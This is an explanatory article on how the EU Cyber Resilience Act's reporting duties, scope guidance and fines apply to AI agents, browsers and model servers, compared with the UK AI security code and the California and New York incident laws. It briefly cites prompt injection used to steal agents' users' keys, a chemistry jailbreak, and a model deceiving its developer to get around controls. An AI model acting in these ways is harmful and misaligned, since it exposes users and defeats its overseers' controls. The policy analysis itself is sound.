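The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigating measure becomes available. Until then it has no fixed due date, but the authorities can ask for progress reports. Counting mitigating measures suits AI systems, whose makers can often reduce a problem without eliminating it.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to the CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the CSIRTs may inform them instead.

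A manufacturer reports to the CSIRT in the country where it mostly makes its decisions about product security. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), this will more often be the location of an engineering site than of a headquarters. An American AI developer that makes all these decisions in California would report in the EU country where it has the most employees. A company that picks the wrong country may have to file again, so it should identify the right one before an attack.

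### What has happened since September

The EU has kept the Cyber Resilience Act's original dates. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, written after the launch, gives the same dates as the 2024 text. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the title of the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify digital law. That title lists the laws the proposal would amend, and the Act isn't among them.

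ENISA opened the platform on the first day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). However, the first version doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. To check the 24-hour limit, authorities will have to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

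No public figures seem to exist yet on how many reports manufacturers have filed, so it is too early to judge whether the duty works. The Commission must assess the platform in a report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments by September 2028. It could publish the number of reports and the median delay long before then without revealing any vulnerability.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but manufacturers don't have to report attacks they knew about before it began. Twenty-five days before that date, CISA listed the browser flaw in Ray as exploited, so Anyscale would not have had to report the attacks if it already knew about them.

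It is also unclear whether authorities can punish a late report yet. *It's LIVE* describes the reporting duty as enforceable from 11 September 2026, but the Act brings forward only the article on reporting and the chapter on bodies that assess products. This suggests that the article on fines applies from December 2027. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €600 million.

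### Which AI products the Act covers

The Commission published guidance on the Act's scope on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Mondaq expects the authorities to rely on it. The guidance treats AI products very differently depending on how people get them and whether anyone makes money from them.

The guidance covers "apps and computer programs, whether digitally or physically distributed" (quoted in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out*, 2026). A free program counts if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, such as a subscription to the model behind it. Downloadable agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI therefore all seem to be covered, even though Codex is open source.

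The model usually runs on the company's servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. A coding agent can't work without its model, so the servers probably count. This is less clear for a small firm whose agent uses another company's model, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

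From December 2027, the makers of these agents will need a risk assessment that justifies their defaults. Anthropic, for example, would have to explain why Claude Code is secure with its sandbox off. Makers of ordinary software can do the assessment themselves, but web browsers are on a list of products subject to stricter procedures. An AI browser may therefore receive more scrutiny than a coding agent that can run any command on its user's computer.

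Versions sold before that date are exempt from the new requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. Adding functions that increase the risk generally counts as a substantial modification, so an agent that changes every few weeks is unlikely to stay exempt for long. Unfinished software is also exempt, but only for the time needed to test it, so calling a product a preview won't help much.

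The Act's definition of a vulnerability, "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, seems broad enough to include prompt injection. If criminals hid instructions in a web page and used them to steal keys from an agent's users, the agent's maker would probably have to report it. Jailbreaks fit less well, since most of the Act's requirements protect data and devices rather than restrict what a model may tell its user.

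Volunteers who run an open-source model server have no duties under the Act if nobody earns money from it. Donations don't change this unless people effectively have to donate to get the software or its updates. A server like Ollama would be covered if its makers sold a service through it, and they would then have to consider whether publishing its port with no login is a secure default.

Some organisations fall between the two as "open-source software stewards". These are legal entities, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation may well be one. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined.

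Stewards must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions this duty alongside the September 2026 start date, but the article that imposes it on stewards does not apply until December 2027.

A company that builds the volunteers' server into a paid product becomes responsible for the security of the whole product. It must check the server before using it and handle any vulnerabilities in it. These duties protect a hospital that buys the product, but not a researcher who downloads the server directly.

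According to the guidance, software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses "is not, on that basis alone, a product with digital elements", so the Act does not protect people who use a chatbot offered only on a website. If the company also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and the servers it depends on are probably part of it. The company would then have to secure the model for app users but not, under this law, for website users, though it will probably run one system for both.

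Other EU rules on network security apply to larger cloud providers, but they don't include this Act's duties on product defaults and disclosure. It is also unclear whether the Act covers model weights that people download without any program, because it defines software as "computer code" and weights are numbers.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, builds on the 2023 guidelines and is specific to AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to retirement, and it calls for developers and the organisations that run AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. It makes no exception for models offered only online, so it covers the clearest gap in the EU law.

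The code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed it into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard uses "shall", but a company only has to meet those requirements if it wants to claim that it follows the standard. A customer can make the standard binding by putting it in a contract.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the requirements it covers. According to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a review for the French open-source community, no standard had this status by mid-September 2026. Following the ETSI standard may therefore be good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't prove compliance. The Act doesn't define a secure default, and manufacturers have only a year left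 to prepare, so they need standards with this status soon.

### Incident laws in California and New York

American states have focused on serious accidents with the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of these models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

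Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve actual harm, such as a stolen or uncontrolled model causing death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An ordinary vulnerability doesn't count, even if criminals are using it to steal passwords.

The EU law covers that theft if the product is within its scope, and the state laws cover the catastrophe. The chemistry student's jailbreak falls outside all three. No criminal has used it and nobody has been hurt, so the companies she tells have no duty to report it to a regulator or to warn one another. Lawmakers could close this gap with a narrow duty to report universal jailbreaks that give serious help with weapons before anyone is harmed.

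### Reports of unpatched flaws

The main security objection to the EU's reporting duty is that it collects information about flaws that have no patch. If an agent is available in every EU country, its maker's report can reach 27 national teams as well as ENISA. As with FLARE-AI's reports, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A government could also be tempted to pass a report to its own hackers.

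The Act partly addresses the first concern. Manufacturers report only flaws that attackers are already using, so the flaws are no longer fully secret, though a leak could still expose to everyone a flaw that only one criminal group knew. The 24-hour warning requires very little technical detail, and the 72-hour notification requires only the general nature of the flaw and the attack. A manufacturer should therefore not include a working exploit.

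The CSIRT that first receives a report can also delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, for example during a coordinated disclosure or when a fix is expected soon. In rarer cases, even ENISA initially receives only general information. These exceptions protect secrets but slow warnings, and the Commission must examine their effect in its 2028 assessment.

The Act addresses the second concern less well. ENISA may share information about unpatched flaws only with people who need to know, but the articles on reporting don't forbid a government from using a report for its own attacks. An explicit ban would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency, but it would give manufacturers more reason to report promptly and in detail.

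### The burden on small projects

Open-source developers worried about the law as soon as the Commission proposed it in 2022, mainly because the proposal did not make clear what would count as commercial activity. Fermigier concludes that the final text and the guidance exempt individual contributors and projects that earn no money. This exemption is reasonable, because a volunteer facing a large fine would probably stop publishing software.

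The Act gives small companies only limited relief. Those with fewer than 50 employees can't be fined for missing the 24-hour early-warning deadline, but they still have to meet the later reporting deadlines and, from December 2027, all the other requirements. Authorities must consider a company's size when setting fines, and national CSIRTs must offer small manufacturers help with reporting. A two-person start-up that sells an AI agent would still need to write a risk assessment and maintain its product for years.

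The law could also increase the work of volunteers who are exempt from it, because every company that uses their code must report the vulnerabilities it finds there. Many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. The duty to share fixes should help if companies send usable patches and check whether someone else has already reported the problem.
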